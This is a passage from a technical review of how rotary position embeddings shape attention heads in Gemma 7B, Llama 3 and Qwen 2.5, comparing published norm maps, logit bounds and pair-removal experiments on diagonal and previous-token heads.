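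| Change to the ten pairs | Each pair's contribution at offset *r* | Logit at offset 0 | Logit at offset 1 | Logit at offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a cos(rθ) + b sin(rθ) | 7.31 | 10 | 7.31 |
| Sine component deleted | a cos(rθ) | 7.31 | 5.45 | 0.96 |
| Left unrotated | a | 7.31 | 7.31 | 7.31 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li's intervention, deleting the sine component, makes this head attend more to the current token than to the previous one. The other two changes both spread its attention evenly, because one gives every key a score of 7.31, the other gives every key a score of zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

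Leaving pairs unrotated has the same effect as removing them here only because every token has the same key. In a head whose keys vary with content, an unrotated pair still contributes *a*, the plain dot product of query and key, which helps match a query to a suitable key. Removing the pair loses this contribution as well as any positional information. The p-RoPE scheme of Barbero and colleagues stops the slowest pairs from rotating but keeps their coordinates in the dot product, so it tests only whether the model needs those pairs to rotate.

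This distinction helps reconcile two results about slow pairs. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes earlier work in which switching slow pairs to NoPE in a trained model did little harm. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that recall collapsed when slow pairs were set to zero in retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, but not when the same number of fast or random pairs were. Both results would follow if slow pairs carried content that the heads need and their rotation mattered little. The retrieval paper's explanation is instead that the slow pairs encode long-range position, but zeroing them removes both content and position, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

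Testing one pair at a time can wrongly suggest that no pair matters when a mechanism is spread over several. Removing the single fastest pair from the ten-pair head reduces the previous token's lead over its neighbours from 2.69 to 2.23, and removing any other pair reduces it by less. The retrieval experiments had a similar outcome. Recall fell gradually as more slow pairs were set to zero, and no single pair was critical.

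The apparent effect of removing a pair also depends on what is measured. Cheng and colleagues removed fast, medium or slow pairs from slash-dominant heads and measured the attention remaining at each head's usual offset, which tests the pattern directly. A test based on the model's prediction error can miss a broken pattern if another head performs the same function. Even a clear effect shows only that this trained model depends on the pair. Li distinguishes this dependence from necessity, because a model trained without the sine component might learn another way to produce the pattern.

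Some experiments let the model adapt after the change. In *EliteKV*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) choose which pairs should keep rotating in each head. They start with none and repeatedly add the pair whose rotation brings the scores closest to the original ones. In the two-pair example, this method would pick the fast pair first, whereas ranking by norm would pick the slow one. They then trained Llama 2 7B further with 4 to 32 of its 64 pairs rotating. Their method beat ranking by norm at every setting, but only by 0.3 to 0.45 points in the average score over eight benchmarks.

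Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison in smaller models, keeping one pair in eight rotating. The table shows the drop in average benchmark score after further training, compared with a model that kept all its rotations.

| Pairs kept rotating | 135-million-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest norm in each head | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.49 | 0.62 |
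| Fastest | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Slowest | 6.49 | 1.21 |

Choosing the rotating pairs by norm did no better than spacing them evenly, and keeping only the slowest pairs rotating did worst in both models. But further training lets a model learn to track position with whichever pairs still rotate, so these scores measure how well it can recover from losing certain rotations. They are weak evidence about which rotations its heads relied on before.

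### Averages over heads

Averaging over heads can hide the few that attend by position. Suppose one head in a layer of Gemma 7B has a norm of 10 in the fastest pair and the other fifteen have a norm of 1. The layer's average is 1.56, the same as if all sixteen heads had a norm of 1.56. In a 32-head layer of Llama 3 8B, with one head at 10 and the rest at 1, the average would be 1.28. Barbero and colleagues average over heads in their layer-by-layer plots, and the positional heads in Gemma's first layer stand out only when they plot each head separately.

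The problem grows when the average covers a whole model. If ten of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads had all their energy in fast pairs and the rest had none there, the average spectrum would have about 1 percent of its energy in fast pairs. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie plot spectra averaged over heads for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 2 7B. Energy in those plots is concentrated at low speeds, but a small number of heads could still depend entirely on the fastest pairs.

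## Positional heads in Gemma 7B

The idea that positional heads rely on the fastest pairs comes largely from a study of one model, Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues released the study in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They measured how the model's query and key norms are distributed across the rotary pairs, found a few heads with unusually large norms in the fastest pairs, and examined those heads' attention patterns.

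### The norm maps

Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and recorded the norm of each query's and key's part in each of the 128 pairs. They averaged these norms over tokens to get one query norm and one key norm per pair in each head, or 57,344 of each across the model. According to *Gemma*, each of the 16 heads in a layer has its own keys, so a large key norm belongs to a single head, unlike in Llama 3 8B.

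Barbero and colleagues averaged the norms over the heads of each layer and found that most of the norm was in the slow pairs. The fast pairs had little, mostly in the first and last layers. The middle pairs also had small but nonzero norms, and the researchers accept that these pairs could still play a role.

They made the same plot for the values, which RoPE does not rotate, and found no clear pattern. This suggests that the uneven norms of the queries and keys are related to the rotation. They also repeated the query measurements on Italian and Chinese text, Python code and additions of two large integers. The maps were almost the same each time, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to Shakespeare's English. But a stable norm map doesn't show that a particular head attends in the same way to all these texts. Cheng and colleagues later tested that more directly and found that most slash-dominant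 heads in Gemma 7B and two other models kept their pattern on prompts of 6,000 random tokens.

### Heads 5 and 8 in the first layer

Of the 16 heads in the first layer, only heads 5 and 8 have large norms in the fastest pairs. Their attention weights show that head 5 is a diagonal head and head 8 is a previous-token head. Head 8 in the last layer, which is a diagonal head, has the same concentration of norm in the fastest pairs.

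The layer numbers reported for these heads may not match those in the released model. Barbero and colleagues call the first layer "Layer 1" and the last "Layer 27", but Gemma 7B has 28 layers. The last layer would be 28 if they counted from one, and the first would be 0 if they counted from zero.

Head 8 is in the first layer, so its pattern must come from its own rotation. The diagonal head in the last layer could also be using positional information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

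Barbero and colleagues say that high use of the fastest pairs was a "remarkably consistent" way to find positional heads. They don't report how many heads they found this way, how many of those were not positional, or how many positional heads they missed. Their appendix shows the queries, keys and attention of three positional heads in Gemma 7B, two of them diagonal. It also shows the apostrophe head, which has visible norm in the fastest pairs but attends by content as well as position. Large norms in the fastest pairs are therefore a reason to inspect a head, but they don't show on their own that it is positional.

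Gemma 7B probably has many more diagonal heads than these two. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) measured attention on 50 sequences of stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code. In 9.5 percent of Gemma 7B's heads, or about 43 of 448, at least 40 percent of the attention was on the main diagonal. That threshold is much looser than the strict definition of a diagonal head, and the count does not show which frequencies these heads use.

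### Whether the heads follow the construction

Barbero and colleagues claim that Gemma learns something "strikingly similar" to their theoretical construction. In the diagonal version of this construction, a token's query equals its key, so its logit against itself reaches the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the largest value the two vectors' lengths allow (the product of the lengths divided by √256). The researchers compared the logits with this bound in three heads, using BOS and the seven tokens after it. The table shows their numbers converted to percentages of the bound.

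| Token | First-layer head 5 (diagonal): own token | First-layer head 5: previous token | Last-layer head 8 (diagonal): own token | Last-layer head 8: previous token | First-layer head 8 (previous-token): own token | First-layer head 8: previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 87 | – | 76 | – | −41 | – |
| 1 | 66 | −5 | 87 | −15 | 4 | 41 |
| 2 | 77 | 38 | 86 | 29 | 7 | 45 |
| 3 | 79 | 17 | 88 | 57 | −1 | 18 |
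| 4 | 70 | 21 | 84 | 49 | 7 | 32 |
| 5 | 70 | 35 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 35 |
| 6 | 81 | 43 | 91 | 17 | 4 | 31 |
| 7 | 74 | 45 | 86 | 9 | 5 | 24 |

Excluding BOS, the two diagonal heads average 74 and 86 percent of the bound on the token itself, so their queries and keys are strongly aligned. Random vectors of this size would average zero percent, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The previous-token head averages only 32 percent on the previous token, which is well above chance but far below the 100 percent of the exact construction.

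Even for the diagonal heads, these percentages test only half of what the construction requires. They compare each token's query with its own key, but the construction also requires every token to have the same query and the same key. The query and key lengths, at least, are far from constant. In first-layer head 5, the bound ranges from 122 to 484 over the seven ordinary tokens.

A head could also get a diagonal pattern partly from content, if each token's query resembled its own key more than it resembled other tokens' keys. The logits are consistent with this. In the exact construction, which rotates identical vectors, the previous token's logit would be at least 54 percent of the token's own, because no pair turns faster than one radian per token and the cosine of one radian is 0.54. The two diagonal heads give twelve cases in which the previous token is not BOS. In nine of them the previous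 token's logit is below 54 percent of the token's own, and in one of those it is only 11 percent. Keys that differ between tokens could explain these larger drops, as could phases that move the peak slightly past offset 0, toward the future tokens that the causal mask hides.

### Why the previous-token head is further from the bound

A previous-token head is no harder to represent than a diagonal head. Its keys need an extra rotation of one token's worth in every pair, but this rotation is a fixed matrix. Multiplying a diagonal head's key matrix by it gives a previous-token head with exactly the same norms. Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to fall further short than the diagonal head because they considered the extra rotation more complicated to learn than making queries and keys equal. It may well be harder to learn.

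A simpler reason to expect a gap is that a diagonal head compares a query and a key made from the same residual vector, while a previous-token head compares vectors made from two different tokens. In a diagonal head, the parts specific to that token can therefore line up too, whereas only the parts that all tokens share can line up reliably in a previous-token head. The token-specific parts still add to the lengths of the query and key, which raises the bound.

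The bound also counts norm in pairs that don't contribute to the pattern or that lower every logit equally, so the logit for the previous token can be far below the bound even when the fast pair peaks exactly at that token. For example, token 5 in the previous-token head has a bound of 54.5, but its logit is 19.0 for the previous token and 4.6 for itself. A fast pair turning at one radian per token, with a strength of 31.2 and its peak at offset 1, would give 31.2 and 16.9. Adding a slow pair that subtracts 12.3 from every logit would then give the observed values. These strengths are invented to fit the two logits, but the apostrophe head does have a slow pair that lowers the logits of ordinary tokens in this way.

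Something similar must happen in the previous-token head, because the exact construction cannot match its logits. The construction would make a token's own logit at least 54 percent of the previous token's, but in the trained head it is at most 24 percent. Subtracting a constant from both logits would lower this ratio without changing the attention weights. Phases larger than the construction's would also lower it, by moving the peak away from offset 0, but they would raise the logit at offset 2.

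The percentages for this head may also be slightly wrong. The bound on a previous-token logit should use a token's query and the previous token's key. But the published table gives a bound for BOS, which has no previous token, so the calculation seems to have used each token's own key instead. Token 3 has the highest bound and the lowest percentage, 18%. If its key is unusually long, the correct percentage would be higher for token 3 and lower for token 4.

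The previous-token head still strongly favors the previous token, whose logit is 10.6 to 30.1 higher than the current token's. Even the smallest gap gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight. In first-layer head 5, the previous token's logit reaches 17 to 45 percent of the bound when that token isn't BOS, almost the same range as in the previous-token head. It still gets practically no attention, because the current token's logit is at least 35 higher. The published tables give logits only for offsets 0 and 1, so they don't show how much lower the logits are for more distant tokens.

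### Testing the heads by intervention

Barbero and colleagues did not change the rotation in any of these heads, so their norms and logits fit the claim that the fastest pairs produce the pattern but do not test it directly. In a later, related experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that removing fast pairs weakened the pattern in slash-dominant heads.

Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, tested every pair in every head of Gemma 7B by changing one pair at a time in two ways. The first change removed the pair's contribution from the logits, and the second kept it but left it unrotated. After each change, they measured how far the head's attention weights moved, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the original weights). They used 100 book excerpts of up to 8,192 tokens and evaluated the last 128 tokens of each.

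By the second measure, averaged over the heads of each layer, the strongest positional effects in Gemma 7B were in slow pairs, which take roughly 17,000 to 35,000 tokens to complete a turn. These averages do not contradict the findings about heads 5 and 8. Shi and colleagues show maps of individual Gemma heads from layers 14 and 16, so the maps do not cover the heads Barbero and colleagues studied.

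Changing one pair at a time might also fail to detect the fast pairs' role in a head as sharp as first-layer head 5. Barbero and colleagues report that no pair in one of their diagonal heads has a norm above about 10. If the same is true of head 5, a pair can contribute at most 10 × 10 / 16, or 6.25, to a logit, and removing it can change the difference between two logits by at most 12.5. Each token's own logit exceeds the previous token's by at least 35, so the difference would stay above 20 whichever pair was removed, and every pair would appear unimportant for these two tokens.

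The same ceiling implies that head 5 spreads its norm over many pairs. Its median bound over the seven ordinary tokens is 168.5, which would require at least 27 pairs with norms of 10 in both query and key. The 27 fastest pairs in Gemma 7B go down to 0.15 radians per token, a wavelength of 41 tokens. The largest bound, 484, would require 78 pairs, too many for the fast end of the range alone. A convincing test of this head would therefore have to stop many fast pairs from rotating simultaneously and compare the result with stopping the same number of slower pairs.

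### What a diagonal head is for

A previous-token head has an obvious use in the induction circuit, but it is less clear why a model would learn a diagonal head, which attends only to the current token. Barbero and colleagues compare diagonal heads to residual connections but leave their purpose unexplained, and suggest that they may be a training "bug". The comparison is loose because a residual connection passes a token's vector on unchanged, while a diagonal head multiplies it by the value and output matrices before adding the result to the residual stream. The head can therefore compute something new about the token, but only through a linear map of limited rank.

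Súkeník and colleagues propose that diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself, is a way to switch off communication between tokens. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens tends to make their vectors more alike, a problem known as oversmoothing. A head can avoid this by attending to BOS, which typically adds almost nothing to the residual stream, or to the current token. When heads attend to the current token, the layer processes each token separately, as a multi-layer perceptron does, and still gives it a useful update.

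They also try to explain why heads that attend to BOS are more common than diagonal ones. In their simplest example, each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and a diagonal head must match every direction to itself. This requires a query-key matrix with as many independent directions as there are tokens, whereas attending to BOS requires only one. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours BOS. However, their theorems assume that position vectors are added at the input, and they leave a rigorous version for RoPE to future work. RoPE could change the comparison considerably, because the rotation distinguishes positions, so a diagonal head built like the theoretical construction needs only one direction shared by all tokens.

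The share of heads that are diagonal varies a lot between models. Using the same 40 percent threshold, Súkeník and colleagues found that 6 percent of heads in GPT-2 medium and 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B are diagonal, compared with the 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B. Gemma and Llama both use RoPE, so RoPE alone doesn't explain why Gemma has so many.

*Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) treats attention to the current token as more of a defect. In a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, attention to the token's own position was relatively high. The paper argues that this duplicates the work of the feed-forward layers and leaves the attention layer less capacity for using context. That would make a diagonal head redundant, but the measurements are averages for each layer and do not show what any single head contributes.

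In Gemma's first layer, a diagonal head may let the input embeddings differ from the output embeddings, although *Gemma* states that the model uses the same table for both. Such a head receives only the token's embedding, so its output is almost the same vector every time that token appears. In effect, it adds a correction to the input embedding. One could test this conjecture by adding head 5's output for each token directly to that token's input embedding, removing the head, and checking whether the model's predictions change.

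## Near-constant queries and keys in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma

Barbero and colleagues repeated part of their Gemma analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. As in Gemma, query and key norms, averaged over the heads of each layer, were largest in the slow pairs, and the values showed no clear pattern. The region of high norm starts at about the 41st of the 64 pairs. They put the speed of that pair at roughly 0.0001 radians per token, near the 0.0006 at which Gemma's region starts. They suggest that Llama's larger base gives the model more pairs that are slow enough to be useful. The pair's actual speed is about 0.00003, which is further from Gemma's. The base alone gives 0.00027, and Llama 3.1's adjustment for long texts slows a pair with this wavelength by another factor of eight.

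They also plotted the query norms of four heads in the last layer that share one set of keys. One of them, a diagonal head, had much larger norms in the fast pairs than the other three. They did not examine a previous-token head from Llama or run an intervention. The work of Cheng and colleagues covers both. They searched Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 7B for heads that attend to a fixed offset.

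### Slash-dominant heads

A head's average slash score at offset *r* is the attention weight from a token to the one *r* places back, averaged over the tokens of a prompt and then over prompts. Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant at *r* if this score is at least 0.1. They used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. They excluded weights involving the first four positions because opening tokens tend to receive a lot of attention whatever they are.

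A threshold of 0.1 is well above chance, since the last token of such a prompt would give every token a weight of 0.00017 if its attention were uniform. But a head can pass while sending 90 percent of its attention elsewhere, and it can pass at several offsets, as head 0 in Llama's first layer does at offsets 1, 2, 3 and 4. The score also averages over tokens, so a head that puts all its attention on the previous token for one token in ten, and on the BOS token for the rest, scores the same as a head that always gives the previous token a tenth of its attention.

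The table counts the heads that Cheng and colleagues list at each offset. Some heads appear in more than one column.

| Model | All heads | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 448 | 77 | 39 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,024 | 61 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 784 | 23 | 86 | 43 | 8 | 3 |

The counts depend heavily on the threshold. Súkeník and colleagues' cut-off of 40 percent gave fewer diagonal heads in both Gemma and Llama.

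The 50 Llama heads at offset 1 are spread from the first layer to the last, and the first layer has the most. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so L14H26 is the 27th head of the 15th layer.

| Layers | Llama 3 8B Instruct heads with a score of at least 0.1 at offset 1 |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | L0: 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 24, 26; L1: 16, 18, 20 |
| 4–9 | L4: 12; L6: 8, 16; L7: 1, 2, 5; L8: 22; L9: 10, 11 |
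| 11–16 | L11: 16, 19; L12: 19; L14: 8, 9, 11, 26; L15: 0, 7; L16: 22, 29 |
| 17–21 | L17: 4, 5; L18: 26; L19: 8; L21: 4, 7, 10 |
| 25–31 | L25: 20, 22, 23; L27: 29; L28: 26; L29: 8, 26, 27; L30: 10; L31: 6, 15, 24 |

Few of these 50 heads are strong previous-token heads. Only two heads in the whole model, L0H2 (0.560) and L14H26 (0.516), give the previous token more than half of their attention on average. L1H20 is next at 0.333, and the other 47 score between 0.1 and 0.333.

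The lists also help identify the heads in the earlier study. Gemma's L0H4 scores 1.000 at offset 0 and its L0H7 scores 0.904 at offset 1. These are almost certainly the first-layer heads that Barbero and colleagues call 5 and 8, counting from one. If they had counted from zero, their diagonal head would be L0H5, which scores below 0.1 at offset 0. If they also counted from one in Llama 3.1, their diagonal head there is L31H14, which has the highest offset-0 score in Llama 3 (0.961).

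### One vector, repeated

Cheng and colleagues tested how close real heads come, before rotation, to the single query and single key of the theoretical construction. They stacked a head's queries as the rows of a matrix, one row per token, and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The share

r₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

is the fraction of the queries' total squared length that lies along the best single direction. It equals 1 if every query is a multiple of one vector. They did the same for the keys.

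At a share of 0.9, the part of a typical vector off the main direction is a third as long as the part along it, so the vector is about 18 degrees from that direction. The angle is about 12 degrees at a share of 0.96 and about 27 degrees at 0.79.

The share averaged over each model's slash-dominant heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. Averages over all heads were lower. The table lists the three strongest offset-1 heads in each model and their scores on random tokens, discussed below.

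| Head | Score, LongBench v2 | Score, random tokens | Query share r₁ | Key share r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Llama L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
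| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.699 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

Eight of the nine have at least one share above 0.9, and the ninth's larger share is just below 0.9. The nine strongest diagonal heads fit less well, and five of them have neither share above 0.9. One of these five is Gemma's L26H3, which puts nearly all its attention on the current token but has shares of only 0.775 and 0.726. This agrees with the logits of Gemma's diagonal heads, which suggested that such heads partly match a token's content with itself.

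To see what constancy does to the logit, write the query at position *i* as **u** + **e**_i, where **u** is the repeated vector and **e**_i is whatever is particular to that token. Write the key at position *j* as **v** + **f**_j in the same way. If R_r is the matrix that applies every pair's rotation for offset *r* = *i* − *j*, then

logit = **u**ᵀR_r**v** + **e**_iᵀR_r**v** + **u**ᵀR_r**f**_j + **e**_iᵀR_r**f**_j.

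The first term is the positional kernel, a sum of cosines whose amplitudes and phases depend on the head but not on the tokens. Cheng and colleagues argue that this kernel accounts for nearly all the variation in the logit in slash-dominant heads. They also found that the lengths of queries and keys barely vary, with an average relative variation of at most 0.12.

Their argument needs both queries and keys to be constant, but in most of these heads only one of the two comes close. If the keys are constant, **f**_j vanishes and each query ranks the keys purely by offset, although different queries could still prefer different offsets. If only the queries are constant, the third term remains, and a key elsewhere in the text can score higher than the previous token's key because of its content. Qwen's L0H6 is close to the first case, and the three Llama heads are close to the second. Llama's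 keys may vary partly because each set has to serve four heads. The effect of this variation also depends on whether it lies in directions that the rotated query can pick up, which the share does not measure.

### Where the repeated vector comes from

The inputs to these heads are not constant. For Llama's L14H26, the residual vectors have a share of only 0.271, and it takes 400 directions to account for 95 percent of their squared length. The head's query matrix isn't close to rank one either, since it takes 80 of its 128 directions to reach the same level. The matrix must therefore respond strongly to something the residual vectors have in common and weakly to most of the rest.

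Cheng and colleagues looked for the causes of the near-constant queries and keys only in the first layer, where each residual vector is just a token's embedding and they could check the whole vocabulary. The two causes they found were a constant bias and a component that the embeddings share.

In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings all make a similar angle with one axis, so they lie roughly on a cone. For each head, Cheng and colleagues took the input direction that contributes most to its queries or keys and measured every embedding's component along it. The standard deviation of this component was only 4 to 8 percent of its mean in three Gemma heads, and 20 to 34 percent in Llama's L0H0 and L0H2. Along a random direction it was around 1,000 percent, because the components there average close to zero.

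Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias to every query and key, and in the first layer this bias is larger than the part that depends on the token. The key bias of L0H6 has a length of 467, while the token-dependent part has an average length of 7. Across the seven first-layer heads that Cheng and colleagues tabulate, the key bias is 12 to 66 times as long as the token-dependent part, so a first-layer key is nearly the same vector whatever the token. The query bias is 1.3 to 3 times as long in six of the heads and 13 times as long in the other. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the paper's table and conclusion both give the biases as larger.)

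The deeper heads remain unexplained. Llama has no such biases, so the near-constant query of L14H26 must come from a component that residual vectors still share after fourteen layers. Nobody has identified that component in this head.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models need the minor directions by discarding them from query and key matrices that use only a few directions. In Llama this saved 5.9 percent of the query and key parameters and lowered the average score on LongBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, from 38.6 to 38.0. In Qwen it saved 6.5 percent and left the average unchanged. Scores on the coding tasks fell much more, from 49.3 to 36.0 in Llama and from 63.7 to 57.1 in Qwen, while scores on some other tasks improved.

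### Random tokens

If position alone drives these heads, they should also work on meaningless text. Cheng and colleagues built 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, drawing each token at random from the model's vocabulary, and computed the slash scores again. Most heads kept at least half of their original score. The claim that the pattern is intrinsic to the model is based on this result, which amounts to lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05. At offsets 0 and 1, the three strongest heads in each model all scored above 0.5, well above the original threshold. The heads that dropped below 0.1 were weak ones at offsets 3 and 4.

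So grammar and common word pairs cannot be producing the pattern. But if a head's queries and keys were exactly constant, it would score the same on any text. Eight of the nine heads in the table scored higher on random tokens, and three of those scores more than doubled. Ordinary text evidently contains something that draws these heads' attention away from the previous token, perhaps the BOS token or particular keys that match the near-constant query.

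The test also doesn't rule out one kind of content matching. If an earlier head has copied the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, a later head could find the previous token by matching "preceded by X" in the query with "is X" in the key, without using its own rotation. This would work very well on random prompts, because few tokens repeat in 6,000 draws from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so the match is almost always unique. It can't happen in the first layer, which has no earlier heads. In L14H26 the query is nearly constant, so it can carry little information about the preceding token, but the experiment that changes the rotation is a better test.

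### Most heads have concentrated queries and keys

*TriAttention* (2026), a method for saving memory by discarding keys that later tokens are unlikely to attend to, rests on a similar observation made for a different purpose. Its measure of concentration is the mean resultant length,

R = |average query| / average |query|,

which is 1 when all the queries point the same way and 0 when they cancel out. If all the queries have equal length, an R of 0.95 implies a share r₁ of at least 0.90.

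In Qwen3 8B, 84.7 percent of heads had an R above 0.95. In GLM-4.7-Flash, which uses a different attention design, 96.6 percent did. Average concentration in Qwen3 was almost identical on mathematics, code and chat (0.977 to 0.980). The method needs sample text to estimate each head's average query, and the HTML of Google's home page worked about as well as chat transcripts.

*TriAttention* finds high concentration in nearly all heads, which supports the finding that queries and keys are nearly constant but undercuts the idea that constancy sets positional heads apart. Cheng and colleagues found higher shares in slash-dominant heads than in heads generally. The results may be compatible, because the models differ and *TriAttention* illustrates the concentration within each head's dominant pairs (those with the largest product of query and key norms), while Cheng and colleagues measured whole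 vectors. A large constant contribution from a slow pair would make a head look concentrated without affecting where it attends.

*TriAttention* also tested how well the average query and key predict a head's logits. It put the two averages into the sum of cosines and, for each query, computed the correlation between the predicted and actual logits at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 53.5 percent of heads, 0.7 in 13 percent, and 0.9 in fewer than 1 percent. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, so in most heads the kernel captures a broad preference for certain distances, but much of the logit depends on content. The tested offsets omit 0 and 3, so a high correlation does not show that a head can separate the previous token from its neighbours.

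### Leaving some pairs unrotated

Telling neighbouring positions apart depends on how fast the pairs rotate, and Cheng and colleagues tested this directly. They split the 64 pairs of a head into a fast group (pairs 1 to 21), a middle group (22 to 42) and a slow group (43 to 64). They then recomputed the slash score with six evenly spaced pairs from one group left unrotated, which keeps any content those pairs carry.

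Across the slash-dominant heads of all three models, changing the fast group lowered the score most, the middle group mildly, and the slow group least. The table gives the offset-1 scores of the same nine heads.

| Head | Unchanged | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six middle pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
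| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

The three Llama heads keep 11 to 20 percent of their scores without the six fast rotations and at least 95 percent without the six middle ones. Gemma's L0H7 keeps 5 percent without its fast rotations. This experiment directly tests that previous-token head, for which Barbero and colleagues had only norms and logits. It also counts against the identity-matching explanation for L14H26, because a match between "preceded by X" and "is X" would not depend on fast rotation, and the head would have kept most of its score.

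Each label covers a wide range of speeds. In Llama 3 8B, the six fast pairs turn at 1, 0.44, 0.19, 0.085, 0.038 and 0.017 radians per token, and the last three turn too slowly to help much in telling one token from the next. If all 64 pairs had equal strength, these six would supply 41 percent of the drop in logit between the previous token and its neighbours, nearly all of it from the first two. The experiment therefore shows that these heads depend on rotation in the fast third of the range, most plausibly in the fastest pairs, but it doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

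The result for the slow group was largely predictable, since even its fastest pair in Llama turns only 0.00018 radians per token. Comparing the fast and middle groups is more informative, although the middle pairs are also too slow to separate neighbouring tokens. Their mild effect probably comes from distant tokens, where they can break near-ties left by the fast pairs.

Two Gemma heads, L19H13 and L13H3, don't fit the pattern. They lose the same amount whichever group Cheng and colleagues change, which suggests that the modified runs differ from the original in some way unrelated to speed. The paper also describes the grouping only for heads with 64 pairs, but Gemma's have 128. The evidence for Gemma at offset 1 therefore comes mainly from L0H7.

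Diagonal heads lose less of their scores than previous-token heads do when the six fast rotations are removed. The nine strongest keep 57 to 97 percent. Gemma's L0H4 falls only from 1.000 to 0.884, which fits the earlier estimate that it spreads its norm over at least 27 pairs. Diagonal heads probably also benefit from having only one neighbour to reject and from some match of content. So a diagonal head with strong fast pairs, such as the one in Llama 3.1's last layer, may depend on them much less than a previous-token head does.

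### Faint patterns beyond 500 tokens

Cheng and colleagues skipped offsets 5 to 499, where they expected related content nearby to confound the results. They searched again from 500 to 5,000 with a threshold of 0.001, five times an even share of attention over 5,000 tokens. They found many such heads in Qwen, four in Llama and none in Gemma. They attribute the lack of such heads in Gemma to its short context, but Gemma and Llama 3 8B both have a context of 8,192 tokens.

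Near-constant queries or keys also appeared in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma. Stopping the rotation of fast pairs again lowered the scores, but stopping that of middle pairs often raised them. In Qwen's L4H23, for example, the score at offset 1,685 rose from 0.0036 to 0.0103.

These heads do not seem to be specialized for a particular distance. Llama's L0H29 passes at dozens of offsets between 563 and 3,574, which looks more like the side peaks of a sum of cosines. Two other Llama heads, L1H16 and L1H18, pass at 3,827 and are also on the offset-1 list. At 3,827 the three fastest pairs have returned to within about 30 degrees of their angles at offset 1, so the faint line there may be a repeat of the previous-token pattern. Offset 711 is an even closer match but is missing from the list for both heads. This may not count against the explanation, because Cheng and colleagues describe the list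 as a selection.

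## What the slow pairs carry

Barbero and colleagues argue that slow pairs suit matching content because distance hardly affects them. If a query and a key line up in a slow pair, they stay nearly lined up whether the key is 3 tokens back or 300. In the fastest pair, moving the key by one token rotates it by 57 degrees, so the pair's contribution is almost like random noise for content that can appear anywhere.

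The norms in Gemma 7B fit this argument, since they are largest in the slow pairs and the unrotated values don't show this pattern. Barbero and colleagues infer that training shrinks the other pairs because they are not very useful, and conjecture that the narrow bands of high norm in individual heads are "information channels". *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies similar reasoning to heads that retrieve information from far back in a text, and uses their slow pairs to choose which tokens to attend to. Norms alone cannot settle the question, so it helps to look at a head whose slow pair we can read.

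### The apostrophe head

Given the tokens BOS, "I", an apostrophe and "m", Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends from "m" to the apostrophe and from every other token to BOS. On a short text with three apostrophes, the logit is about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, about 2 for BOS, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. An apostrophe one token back therefore gets about 150 times as much weight as BOS, and when there isn't one, BOS gets the most weight.

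Barbero and colleagues attribute the detection of the apostrophe to the fastest pairs. They attribute the default to pair 119, which turns at about 0.0002 radians per token, and for this pair they publish the vectors. Before rotation, ordinary tokens all have roughly the query (−4.1, 11.3) and the key (11.2, −3.5), while BOS has the key (−2.5, 1.3). The dot products are

ordinary key: (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) ≈ −85.5
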